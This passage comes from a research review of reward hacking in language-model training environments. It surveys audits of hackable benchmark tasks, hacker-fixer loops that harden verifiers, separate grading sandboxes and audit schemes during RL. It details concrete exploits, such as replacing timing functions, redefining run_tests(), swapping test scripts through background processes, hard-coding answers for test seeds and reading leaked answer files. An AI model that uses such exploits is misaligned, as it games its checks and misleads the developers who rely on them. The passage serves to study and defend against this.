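The rise from 323 to 409 hackable tasks is harder to explain. Both papers use the same attackers, so the increase can't come from stronger ones. The number of passing runs (4,848) and the 49 environments that people checked are also unchanged. The whole increase comes from the four collections related to Terminal-Bench, which go from 85 hackable tasks to 171, while the fifth collection, SETA, has 238 in both papers. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the change in their description of the audit.

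The numbers are also inconsistent. Bercovich and colleagues ran more than 40,000 attacks and identified 395 tasks with at least one apparent hack. They attacked those tasks again and confirmed 331. All 3,632 of their hacks are on these 331 tasks, so the same hacks can't cover the 409 tasks that Zeng and colleagues report, which is also more than the 395 candidates before confirmation. Zeng and colleagues may have added runs or counted tasks by a different rule while repeating the older total for hacks.

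The low counts for Terminal-Bench probably miss some hackable tasks, though. In a later experiment, Zhong and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro alone make three blind attacks on each of 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, and it passed the verifier on 43 (55.8%). The original audit had found only 28 of the 77 hackable. Some of the 43 may be honest solutions, since a judge marked about a tenth of all passing attack runs as legitimate, but these probably don't account for the whole difference. So 15% is probably too low for Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 53% is plausible but needs an explanation.

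Whether automatically generated environments appear easier to hack also depends on which count is used. An automated pipeline built the SETA tasks, and about 17% of them are hackable. The rate for the four other collections is about 18% by the earlier count and about 35% by the later one, which would make the generated tasks less hackable.

### Wrong fixes in data that trained a model

An attack measures what a verifier would accept. Rajan instead checked the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B for wrong fixes that the tests had accepted when nobody had told the policy to cheat, and put their share at 6.9%. The tasks come from SWE-smith, which creates them by inserting a bug into working code, so the gold patch reverses that change.

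Rajan extracted patches from 3,973 of the 5,016 attempts that trained the model. Only 280 matched the gold patch, which is expected because most bugs can be fixed in several ways. Rajan then ran 873 of the others on the probe inputs, using one patch per task and tasks from 12 projects. About 61% behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the bug report describes.

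The reviewing model, Opus 5.5, judged 60 of those 169 to be wrong. It called 91 harmless because they differed only in things like the order or formatting of the output, and called the other 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the policy's patch followed the bug report more closely than the gold patch did. A model had written the reports, and some didn't match the bug.

Some of the 60 look like ordinary mistakes. One patch to a component that colours source code loads only 400 of its 589 language definitions. Others contain code that can only be there to pass the tests. One has a special case for the exact path that the test checks, and another recognises the tests' random seeds and returns the answers from a table. Both kinds of patch passed the tests and became examples for a new model to imitate.

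Rajan ran the same check on data from R2E-Gym that had been used to train another coding model. Of 485 patches with usable results, 81 (16.7%) differed from the official fix on a case in the bug report, and the reviewing model judged 26 (5.4%) to be wrong. A later run on Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces gave a rate of 2.3%, though with a stricter review.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 57.8% from the attacks, because the tasks are different, the attacker was trying to cheat, and these are shares of rewarded patches rather than of tasks. A 6.9% share of wrong fixes corresponds to a test-suite precision of about 93%. The estimates depend on Claude models at every stage, from writing the probe inputs to judging the differences, so even reviews that agree may share the same mistakes.

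### Corrupting correct answers

Some tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench-Science, ask agents for scientific results like fitted parameters or reconstructed images instead of a patch. A grading script, rather than a conventional test suite, checks whether the numbers are close enough.

Rajan first attacked these graders in the usual way. Sonnet 5.5 worked as an agent for up to an hour per task, with instructions to work out how the grader operates, build an imitation of it and try at least three kinds of attack. It couldn't read the tests or tamper with the grading. It earned no reward on any of the 61 tasks that finished. One-shot attacks hacked 1 of 67 tasks. That task required the agent to decode text stored in DNA, but the attacker noticed that the grader generated the text from a fixed random seed and used the seed to reproduce the text without decoding the DNA.

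Rajan then used grader mutation, which doesn't need an attacker. A script takes the correct output of the reference solution and damages it in a known way, such as multiplying every value by a constant, adding noise, shuffling the rows, cutting off the end or replacing numbers with NaN ("not a number"). Each damaged copy then goes through the task's real grader, which should reject it. If a copy gets full reward, the grader is too loose.

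Rajan made 780 damaged outputs for 40 tasks, and five of the graders accepted at least one that they should have rejected. Four accepted results that were wrong by more than the stated precision. One of these accepted a susceptibility map after Rajan had multiplied every value by 1.34. The fifth grader checks only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, although its task asks for minimum values and their locations. It gave full reward when every location was NaN.

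None of the one-shot attacks had hacked any of these five tasks, and the hour-long attacks had failed on the four they finished. An attacker looks for a way to avoid the work, and calculating the correct map and then scaling it by a third doesn't avoid any. But a policy might produce the same wrong map through a mistake in its method. The grader would reward it, so training would never correct the mistake.

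Mutation finds only the kinds of damage someone has listed, and it needs a correct output to start from. It couldn't have found the DNA exploit, because the output there was correct and only the method was wrong. Deciding what counts as too loose can also require an expert. Rajan fixed four of the five graders, but the limit for the susceptibility map depends on how far the standard method may underestimate the true values.

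### Searching a learned reward for biases

Many language models train on rewards from a reward model, a neural network that learned from human judgments to score answers. It has no readable rules, and there is often no single correct answer to compare against, so an audit has to look for features that raise the score without making the answer better.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, uses a language model to suggest possible biases in plain words, such as "prefers answers with extra spaces". The system tests whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers with that feature, and the language model refines the most promising suggestions over several rounds. In Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, the search found a preference for redundant spacing and for answers with made-up details. This refinement worked better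 than generating many suggestions at once and keeping the best, as it did for Eureka's reward functions.

To test how much the search misses, the researchers also planted known biases in reward models and measured recall, the share of planted biases that the search found. Planted biases may be easier to find than real ones, because a person had to think of them first.

The audits of coding and terminal tasks lack a comparable test. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 35 of the 49 SWE-bench tasks at least once, but that doesn't show whether the other 14 are safe. An auditor could plant exploits in tasks with sound tests and count how many the attacker finds, though this too would test the attacker only on the kinds of exploit the auditor thought of.

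*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for a reward model's biases in its scores instead of starting from guesses. It takes 50 pairs of scored answers and generates explanations for why one answer in each pair did better. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, filtering and merging these explanations left six possible biases, including padding, impressive-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. The last isn't clearly a flaw, since a good answer often should say how likely something is. The researchers used the biases to retrain three reward models, which then did better on tests for this kind of error.

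### Rates, attackers and costs

The API costs that Rajan reports are small. Attacking 50 tasks with Sonnet 4 cost $1.43, or about three cents per task, and checking the 873 training patches cost about five cents each. The terminal audits were much larger, with over 40,000 runs in the first stage, and none of the three papers gives a separate cost for them. The table lists the main rates with the conditions behind them:

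| Tasks or data | Rate | Attacker | What it could read | How passes were confirmed | Reported API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 49 tasks (Rajan) | 22.4% | Claude Sonnet 4 | Bug report, tests, part of the gold patch | Execution beside the gold patch, plus a person's reading | $1.43 for the attack |
| Same 49 tasks (Rajan) | 57.8% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Bug report, tests, part of the gold patch | Execution beside the gold patch | $3.32 for one run with the excerpt and one without |
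| Same 49 tasks (Rajan) | 32.0% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Bug report and tests | Execution beside the gold patch | Included in the row above |
| Terminal tasks, 1,968 with duplicates (Zhong and colleagues) | 16% | Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | Task and workspace | Model judge, 49 environments checked by hand | Not given |
| Terminal tasks, 1,860 (Zeng and colleagues) | 22% | Same three models | Task and workspace | Model judge, 49 environments checked by hand | Not given |
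| DeepSWE, 112 tasks (Rajan) | 8.0% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | One try without the tests, one with them | Extra test that the reference passes and the hack fails | Not given |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, 62 tasks (Rajan) | 3.2% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | One try without the tests, one with them | Extra check that the reference passes and the hack fails | Not given |
| Science graders, 61 tasks (Rajan) | 0% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 as an agent, up to an hour per task | Task and workspace | No passes to confirm | Not given |
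| Science graders, 40 tasks (Rajan) | 12.5% | None (damaged correct outputs) | Not applicable | The real grader accepts a wrong output | No model needed to make the outputs |
| SWE-smith training data, 873 patches (Rajan) | 6.9% | None (patches that earned reward) | Not applicable | Execution, then review by a model | $45.88 for the probes |
| R2E-Gym training data, 485 patches (Rajan) | 5.4% | None (patches that earned reward) | Not applicable | Execution, then review by a model | $26.75 for the probes |

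## Repairing a reward without rejecting correct work

Developers who want to keep a hackable task have to harden it by changing the verifier or the workspace so that the exploit fails and correct work still passes. Hardening raises the verifier's precision, but it can lower recall by rejecting correct work. A verifier that rejects every submission blocks every exploit, and repeated repairs can bring a verifier closer to that extreme without anyone noticing.

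### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues automate the repair by giving language models three roles. The hacker gets the task and tries to earn the reward without solving it. The fixer reads a record of the successful hack and edits the verifier or the files that define the workspace, but it can't change the task's instructions. The solver then attempts the task honestly. If the solver passes, the loop keeps the patch. Otherwise it undoes the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

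The hacker has three tries per round and gets summaries of its failed ones. The loop ends when all three tries fail, or after ten rounds. Before the first round, the solver gets up to four attempts at the unmodified task, and the loop skips the task if they all fail. Without this step, nobody could tell whether the patch caused a later solver failure.

For example, the verifier in KernelBench, the graphics-program benchmark, measures time with a Python function that runs in the same process as the submitted program. The program can therefore replace the function with one that always returns zero, which gives it an infinite speedup. A fixer can make the verifier check that the timing function is the original, or move the timing to a separate process that the submission can't alter. The hacker then has to find another exploit, such as slowing down the reference program, and the fixer works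 on that in the next round.

### Source access and shared fixes

The hacker inside the loop can read the verifier's source, although the attackers that the loop is meant to stop cannot. Access to the source lets a weak hacker find weaknesses that a stronger one might find without it, and fixing those weaknesses works against both. After eight rounds, the loop removes this access to check that the verifier also holds against a hacker who cannot read the source.

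The second aid is a shared repository where a fixer can put any repair that isn't specific to its task, so that fixers on the other tasks can import it. KernelBench's 100 easiest tasks all use the same verifier code, and without sharing, each task's fixer would have to invent the same repair for the clock. In the main run, fixers working on 45 tasks made 171 contributions. The final verifier for the first task contains 15 of them, from 13 other tasks, and nothing from its own fixer.

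Zhong and colleagues tested the loop with and without each aid. The hacker and the fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the resulting verifiers, with and without descriptions of exploits that other people had reported:

| KernelBench verifier | Attacks with hints that succeed | Attacks without hints that succeed | Rounds before the hacker gave up |
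|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | – |
| Loop with neither aid | 52% | 20% | 2 |
| Shared pool only | 6% | 0% | 5 |
| Source access only | 2% | 0% | 8 |
| Both | 0% | 0% | Still finding exploits when the run ended |

The loop with neither aid stopped after two rounds and labeled the verifier robust only because one weak hacker had failed three times, even though half of the hinted attacks still worked.

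### Why KernelBench was easier than Terminal-Bench

The hints for KernelBench described 15 publicly reported strategies, which Gemini 3.1 Pro tried 133 times. Claude Opus 4.7's attack success rate without hints also fell from 61% to 0%. These zeros come from one task, but it is a reasonable stand-in for the others because they share a verifier. With 49 unhinted attempts per model, a true success rate of up to about 6% could still produce no successes.

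The zeros probably overstate how well the verifier would hold up in training. Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier. They argue that this is fair because an attacker that never learns its score would submit the same thing to every version. But a policy in training does learn its score, so it can drop attacks that stop working and repeat those that still earn reward.

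On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, hinted attacks fell only from 50% to 39%. Unhinted attacks fell further, from 39% to 17%.

One reason for the difference is that Terminal-Bench tasks have little in common. One might require a working server and another a debugged statistical model, and each has its own tests. The pool can protect only the setup code that the tasks share, whereas on KernelBench every fixer was improving the same verifier.

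The eight hinted strategies for Terminal-Bench also target the machine more than the tests. The agent and the verifier run in the same container, an isolated computing environment. This lets an attacker replace a program that the verifier will call, such as the shell or the package installer, or leave a background process that swaps out the test script when it appears. Better tests don't help much if the attacker controls the program that runs them. The background process was the most successful strategy, and hardening reduced its success rate only from 87% to 73%.

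People devised these eight strategies, and Gemini 3 Flash rarely tried anything like them, so its fixer had little to respond to. Hardening with the pool but without source access made things worse, raising hinted success from 42.9% to 50.7% after a judging model had removed the honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the fixers had added more shell scripts, which gave the replaced programs more chances to run.

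Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier. One such task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### When the honesty check is too weak

To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the task's reference solution as the solver instead of a language model. The task's instructions recommend load_inline, the standard PyTorch function for compiling custom GPU code, but the reference solution never calls it. While blocking attacks that inspect the verifier's running code, the fixers disabled a Python feature that load_inline needs. The reference solution still passed, so the loop accepted the patch. By the end, the pass rate for honest solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro had fallen from 98% to 0%.

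In round 11, one fixer tested its work with its own load_inline program, noticed the failure and narrowed the patch. Gemini's honest pass rate returned to 94%, but Opus 4.7's reached only 22% because another defence broke the way Opus manages the graphics library. In the next two rounds, the fixer imported the broad version from the pool again, and both rates fell back to 0%.

To repair the verifier, the researchers showed a fixer one honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two defences. Honest pass rates returned to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and attack success stayed at 0%. The published headline results include this repair. But when applied to the earlier verifier from round 5, the same relaxation raised unhinted attack success from 0% to 61%.

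The Terminal-Bench run used a language model as the solver, which should catch fixes that reject correct work, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, the agent has to debug a logistic regression, and the fixer added a test that compares the program's gradients with a reference. The test blocks a hack that fakes the signal for a finished calculation, but it also rejects a correct program that adds regularisation, a common way to prevent overfitting.

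The paper concludes that the loop preserved solver performance, which is hard to reconcile with an 11-point drop in the honest pass rate. But the drop may overstate the harm, because that rate counts whatever the verifier accepts. Some attempts that passed the original tests were presumably wrong, and a better verifier should reject them.

### Grading in a separate sandbox

Before repairing tests, Zeng and colleagues moved grading out of the agent's container. When the agent finishes, their system copies only the expected output files into a fresh container and runs the verifier there. A replaced shell or leftover background process stays in the agent's container.

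The system works out which files to copy by running the reference solution once and recording which files it changes. The first list usually includes the whole working directory, so an attacker can still get altered tests copied. The fixer can therefore edit both the list and the verifier.

The loop then runs for up to 15 rounds with GPT-5.6-Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. The loop's hacker can always read the verifier's source. Stronger models then attack the repaired verifiers. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks used in their comparison of blind and verifier-aware attackers. The hints describe the eight strategies that Zhong and colleagues used.

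| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Blind attacks that succeed | Attacks with hints that succeed | Verifier-aware attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

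The separate sandbox accounts for most of the improvement against hinted attacks, and it doesn't reduce the honest pass rate. Without it, 82.0% of hinted attacks still succeeded after 15 rounds of the loop. The sandbox does almost nothing against an attacker that can read the verifier, because that attacker can look for answers that the tests wrongly accept.

Blind success hardly changes after the fifth round, while verifier-aware success keeps falling but is still high at the end. Opus 5 found an exploit for 71.6% of the tasks in at least one of three verifier-aware attempts. A policy in training can't read the verifier's source but gets many more attempts, so its chance of finding an exploit is probably between the blind and verifier-aware figures.

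These results show that a weaker model can harden tasks against stronger ones, but its hacker had to be able to read the source. When Luna's hacker worked blind, Opus 5's verifier-aware success fell only to 91.2%. The method also reduced the two other attackers' blind success, from 43.5% to 7.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 23.2% to 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sol also decided which passing attacks counted as hacks, including its own, so the judgement behind its figures is less independent.

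The results on the automatically generated SETA tasks were weaker. Opus 5's blind success rate on 155 tasks fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, but honest pass rates also fell, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and by eight points for Gemini. Across Terminal-Bench, KernelBench and SETA, Opus 5 had hacked 295 tasks blind before hardening, and all three of its blind attempts failed on 201 of them (68%) afterwards.

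### Three checks on every patch

Zeng and colleagues replaced the single solver with three validation gates, and the loop keeps a patch only if it passes them all:

- In patch review, a model compares the verifier before and after the change. It rejects patches that remove real checks, hide the tests or change what counts as finishing the task.
- In replay, the system reruns a stored set of correct solutions, and every one has to pass.
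- In the fresh solve, a model attempts the task with only the original instructions.

One task is to write a command-line image classifier. The fixer blocked an exploit and narrowed the list of files to copy, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. But the fresh solver's correct program failed because part of it was in cli_tool.py, which was no longer on the list. The loop rejected the patch, and the fixer added the file to the list and kept its new checks.

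Without any of the gates, Opus 5's honest pass rate fell to 71.2%, from 91.2% with the full system. Verifier-aware attacks also succeeded slightly less often (57.5%), probably in part because the stricter verifiers rejected more submissions of every kind.

Each gate's contribution is harder to determine. Removing only the replay step lowered honest passes to 87.6%, while removing only the fresh solve or only the patch review didn't lower them. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The gates seem to compensate for one another. In the image classifier example, the fresh solve caught an error that replay missed.

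### One repair or many

A cheaper approach is to collect many exploits at the start and fix them all at once. Zeng and colleagues gave the hacker up to 45 attempts, the same maximum as in 15 rounds of three, stopped after 15 successful attacks, and let the fixer make a single repair:

| Method | Honest attempts that pass | Blind attacks that succeed | Verifier-aware attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
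| One repair, with the gates | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without the gates | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Repeated repair, with the gates | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

In their main discussion, Zeng and colleagues compare repeated repair with the 72.5% figure, which gives a gap of about nine points. The version with the gates is a closer comparison because the repeated repairs also had to pass them, and the gap is then about 20 points.

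Repeated repair cost $1.45 per task in recorded model fees, compared with $0.24 for a single repair. Both figures leave out some calls, such as those for patch review. A single repair with six times the budget might have done better, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

A single repair can miss exploits that appear only after the first fix. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the attacker first submitted altered tests along with its code. Once the verifier used its own tests, the attacker disabled the comparison function they relied on. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that too. Opus 5 beat the version repaired only once, which still left the comparison function exposed, in all three verifier-aware attempts. It beat the repeatedly repaired version in none.

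### Exploits and the fixes that stopped them

Most of the exploits in these papers fall into a few types. The table lists some with the fix that the researchers or their fixers used:

| What the attacker did | What the fix changed |
|---|---|
| Replaced the clock | A separate process measures the time |
| Replaced a program that the verifier calls | The verifier runs in a fresh container |
| Submitted its own version of the tests | The verifier keeps its own copy |
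| Read the reference program's saved answers | The submission runs before those answers exist |
| Did the real work only during the correctness check, and not while the clock ran | The verifier checks the output of every timed run |
| Stored one correct answer and returned it each time | Every run gets a new input |
| Wrote log entries saying that a process had shut down | The verifier watches the process itself |
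| Invented an intermediate file to skip a step | The grader recalculates the file and compares |

Several of these fixes come from one KernelBench task, in which the program must average a large array of numbers. Each attack appeared after the fixer had blocked the previous one. After five repairs, the hacker failed three times in a row, and the loop labelled the task robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit. It did the averaging on the computer's main processor and gave only trivial work to the graphics processor, which was the only one the verifier timed.

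### Simple restrictions without a search

Developers can apply many such restrictions before a hacker finds the weakness. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how much this helps. Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 worked on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. The instructions didn't mention monitoring or cheating, and a set of rules flagged exploits in the logs.

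In one task, the model has to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. The original workspace contained an index file for the grader that listed the answers. OpenAI's o3 found the file and copied the answers. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task honestly.

Four kinds of restriction each reduced the share of runs with an exploit, and together they nearly eliminated it:

| Restriction | Runs with an exploit |
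|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes that must carry through every step | 5.2% |
| A recalculated check after each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files that the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict input rules and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If the four measures worked independently, the combination would leave about 1.3%, so they overlap very little. Task success was 83.2% before the measures and 82.8% after. As with the separate sandbox on Terminal-Bench, restricting what the model can reach blocked almost no honest work. Adding checks on the answer is riskier, because each check can reject a correct solution that its writer didn't anticipate.

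The 6.5% baseline is higher than the roughly 4.6% average of the 13 model rates that Thaman lists. The baseline may include the longer or harder versions of the tasks. Every model cheated more on harder versions, which had more data and tighter limits but the same available exploits. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and o3's rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. A low rate on easy tasks may therefore not last when developers make the tasks harder.

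### Running the repair tests

The usual way to repair the reward for a bug-fixing task is to add a test that the exploit fails. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks that an audit had marked for repair, eight of which were hackable. A gate first ran each new test on the gold patch, the official fix, since a test that rejects it is useless. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the gold patch, which is the 61.9% defect rate mentioned earlier. Typical mistakes were a wrong import path or an argument given twice. One test expected a Django function that encodes HTML symbols to decode them.

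A model then judged whether each test would block the exploit it was written for. In the run without the gate, its verdicts implied that seven of the eight hackable tasks were repaired. When Rajan ran the tests on both the gold patch and the exploit, only one task turned out to be repaired.

Over four runs, the judge claimed 92 times that a test blocked an exploit. Running the tests could settle 61 of these claims, of which 31 were right. With the gate in place, 26 of 42 claims were right. The other 16 tests correctly passed the gold patch but also passed the exploit.

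The gated run repaired two of the eight tasks, but a later experiment had overwritten the file of exploits. As a result, 19 of the 20 exploit texts the model wrote tests against differed from the confirmed versions, and the software raised no error. The results on these eight tasks therefore can't show how much the gate improves repairs.

A later version of the pipeline did much better by running each test and accepting it only if it passed on the gold patch and failed on the wrong fix. Rajan applied it to 324 wrong fixes in the data that trained SWE-agent-LM-32B, and it produced such a test for 290 (90%) of them. For the other 34, the model never wrote a test that met both conditions. The pipeline also produced a test for each of the nine wrong fixes that Rajan found in a sample of Nvidia's training data. As in the earlier check of this data, only models had labelled the fixes as wrong.

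Each of these tests only has to separate one wrong patch from one correct patch, so it may still accept other wrong patches or reject other correct ones. Rejecting correct work is a real risk, since the model-written suites in SWEPatchTest rejected many correct patches. Rajan ran some of the new tests on 437 passing patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard. The tests rejected 31, of which 12 were already known to be wrong. Nobody had reviewed the other 19, so they could be wrong or correct. The replay step in Zeng and colleagues' loop is a better safeguard against rejecting correct work, since each patch to the reward has to accept a whole collection of correct solutions.

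### Exploits left after a large manual repair

People also leave exploits behind when they repair tasks. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks for version 2, which took 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes per task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still hacked 23 of the 100 version 2 tasks that Rajan sampled.

One hack was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but it rejected only the two used in the tests. Better isolation wouldn't stop either hack, because the submitted code runs normally and the tests check too little.

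The 23% is a minimum, because a further 35 tasks had a passing patch that Rajan's checks couldn't classify as right or wrong. The 23% also doesn't measure how much the 404 hours of work improved the benchmark, because Rajan didn't run the same attacks on the original version. Every hack Rajan counted came with a test that blocks it, so attacking a benchmark after its repair seems an easy way to find and fix what the repair missed.

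Terminal-Bench 2.1 has a similar gap. Its maintainers repaired problems in about 30% of the tasks in version 2.0, using a workflow with human approval. Rajan had found four wrong solutions on the public leaderboard that the old verifiers accepted. They came from two tasks, and version 2.1 fixes neither task. In one, the agent must write a program that draws random samples from a given distribution. The submitted program is wrong for skewed distributions, but the verifier tests it only on the normal distribution, which is symmetric.

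## Catching exploits while the policy trains

Repairs made before training address only known exploits, and the policy changes as it trains. An exploit it almost never uses at the start can become its main strategy a hundred steps later. Developers therefore also need to monitor the policy and correct the reward during training.

In *Steering RL Training*, the small open model Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers before training. Someone who read 500 of those answers would have had a 64% chance of seeing no hacks or attempts. But training produced 256 rollouts per step, or 25,600 in 100 steps. Even at the starting rate, about 23 of those would be hacks or attempts, and training reinforces the ones that earn reward. Without any countermeasure, the policy was hacking after 80 to 100 steps in every run, and after training it hacked in about 79% of test answers.

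Such a rise is hard to forecast from early rollouts. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate how often a policy would use an exploit that was still rare. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

Reading the rollouts can reveal exploits that an earlier check missed. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training agents on a mix of tasks, gives several examples from coding. In one, the model used a Git command to find the official fix for a Django bug. In another, it copied finished code from a leftover build folder. The researchers then deleted the build files, the duplicate source folders and the history that exposed fixes, and they protected the test files from changes.

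The reward can't replace this kind of inspection. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. Extra checks on some answers can reduce hacking and increase correct work, provided the correction is stronger than the incentive to hack that the verifier's errors create.

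### Auditing some of the rewarded answers

Developers sometimes have a stricter verifier that takes too many resources to run on every rollout. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of checks with such a verifier during GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task.

One of their two environments comes from *Steering RL Training*. The policy solves programming problems from LeetCode, and the verifier calls a function named run_tests(). If the policy's code defines a function with that name, it replaces the real one, so the policy can write a test that always passes. The strict verifier runs the problem's real tests.

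An answer that passes the weak verifier earns a = 3.5, and a well-formed answer that fails earns b = 0.5. If an audit shows that a passing answer is a hack, its reward becomes

2b − a = −2.5

which is as far below the reward for a failed attempt as the hack was above it. If the strict verifier checks a hack with probability p, the hack's average reward is

(1 − p) · a + p · (2b − a) = a − 2p(a − b) = 3.5 − 6p

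This falls to 0.5, the reward for failing, at p = 1/2. The result doesn't depend on a and b. With a general reward c for a caught hack, the break-even probability is (a − b)/(a − c):

| Share of hacks audited | Caught hack gets 0.5 | Caught hack gets −2.5 | Caught hack gets −11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.20 | 2.90 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 2.90 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| 33% | 2.51 | 1.52 | −1.45 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 | −4.00 |
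| 100% | 0.50 | −2.50 | −11.50 |

If a caught hack only gets the reward for failing, hacking has a higher average reward than failing honestly until the audits catch every hack. The audit rate needed to remove the advantage of hacking also depends on how often the policy succeeds honestly. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, their average reward is 1.1, and with a penalty of −2.5 for caught hacks, hacking loses its advantage once the audit rate reaches 40%.

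By this calculation, random audits of a third of the passing answers should fail, and they did. Li and colleagues got much better results from the same budget by choosing which answers to check. Their version of GRPO also divides each attempt's weight by the spread of rewards in its group. In a group of 16 attempts, a single hack among 15 failures gets a weight of +3.75, while each of 12 hacks among four failures gets only +0.56. Checking the lone hack therefore reverses a weight almost seven times as large. With the −2.5 penalty, the weights in such groups keep their size but change sign, while a reward of 0.5 only sets them to zero.

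The method checks whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing answers, until the budget runs out. Passes in these groups were more likely to be hacks. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the checks found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% when the order was random.

They started each run from a policy that was already hacking in about a quarter of its rollouts, and trained for 40 more steps with a budget of 33% of passing answers:

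| Which passing answers were checked | Hacks among rollouts in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Single answers at random | 45.6–55.8% |
| Whole groups in random order | 36.3–51.7% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Close to 0% |

The ranges cover three random seeds. Hacking disappeared within about ten steps under the last method. This method also used about half as many checks as the random methods, because fewer hacks meant fewer passing answers to check. Accuracy on new problems was about the same as with random groups.

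The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. When Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the fewest passes but gave caught hacks a reward of 0.5, 46.4% of late rollouts were hacks, compared with 0.04% when the reward was −2.5. The method worked when the checking budget covered 20% of passing answers but failed at 10%, where 40% to 45% of late rollouts were hacks. Raising the penalty to −11.5 at the 10% budget suppressed hacking for about 15 steps before it returned.

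A developer could test an audit plan on a sample of answers before using it. Li and colleagues added up the weights that each plan would give to hacks in about 1,000 groups of answers from the starting policy. The sign of the total correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, though nobody has compared this method with a simpler forecast.

In the second environment, Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model combines given numbers to reach a target, and the usual hack is to change the target. With random group audits, hacking late in training was 50.1%, compared with 0.08% for the method that starts with the fewest passes. Another fix for random audits is to divide the correction by the audit probability, so that on average it matches a check of every answer. At a 28% budget, a caught hack then gets a reward of −5.94. This also suppressed hacking, but accuracy on new problems was 6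 to 12 points lower than with Li and colleagues' method. Their method was about as accurate as checking every passing answer and needed only 28% as many checks.

All of this requires a strict verifier that developers can trust. In both environments, the verifier needed little compute and was reliable. A reliable verifier is harder to build for bug-fixing tasks, since GPT-5.6-sol's test suites in SWEPatchTest accepted only about half of the correct patches. If a suite like that served as the strict verifier, many correct patches would get a reward of −2.5, and the policy would do better by submitting something that fails. A strict verifier that misses some hacks would push the policy towards those hacks.

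Checking the groups with the fewest passes first also depends on catching hacking early. In runs with the weaker correction, hacking spread until over 80% of hacks were in groups with at least 12 passes, and this ordering was no better than checking groups at random. The experiments covered only 40 steps, so they don't show whether hacking returns later.

### Training a detector against an attacker

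Rewards from a reward model trained on human judgements often have no strict verifier. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector instead.

The first stage is a contest between two models while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring answers. The Auditor is a small network that takes as input the activations the reward model computes just before its final score. For each answer, the Auditor estimates A, the probability that the answer is genuine.

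The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus a multiple of log A, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. If the estimate is 90%, log A is −0.11, which barely lowers the reward. If it is 5%, log A is −3.0. A further term discourages the Hacker from writing text unlike the original model's.

The Auditor learns from examples of genuine answers and exploits. The genuine examples are answers that people preferred, which the researchers also checked with measures specific to each task. The exploits are Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer but don't resemble it in the reward model's activations. After a warm-up period, the Auditor trains only when the Hacker is getting past it. It also trains on Hacker answers it previously missed, to keep it from forgetting earlier exploits.

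In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on

R_gated = R × A^γ

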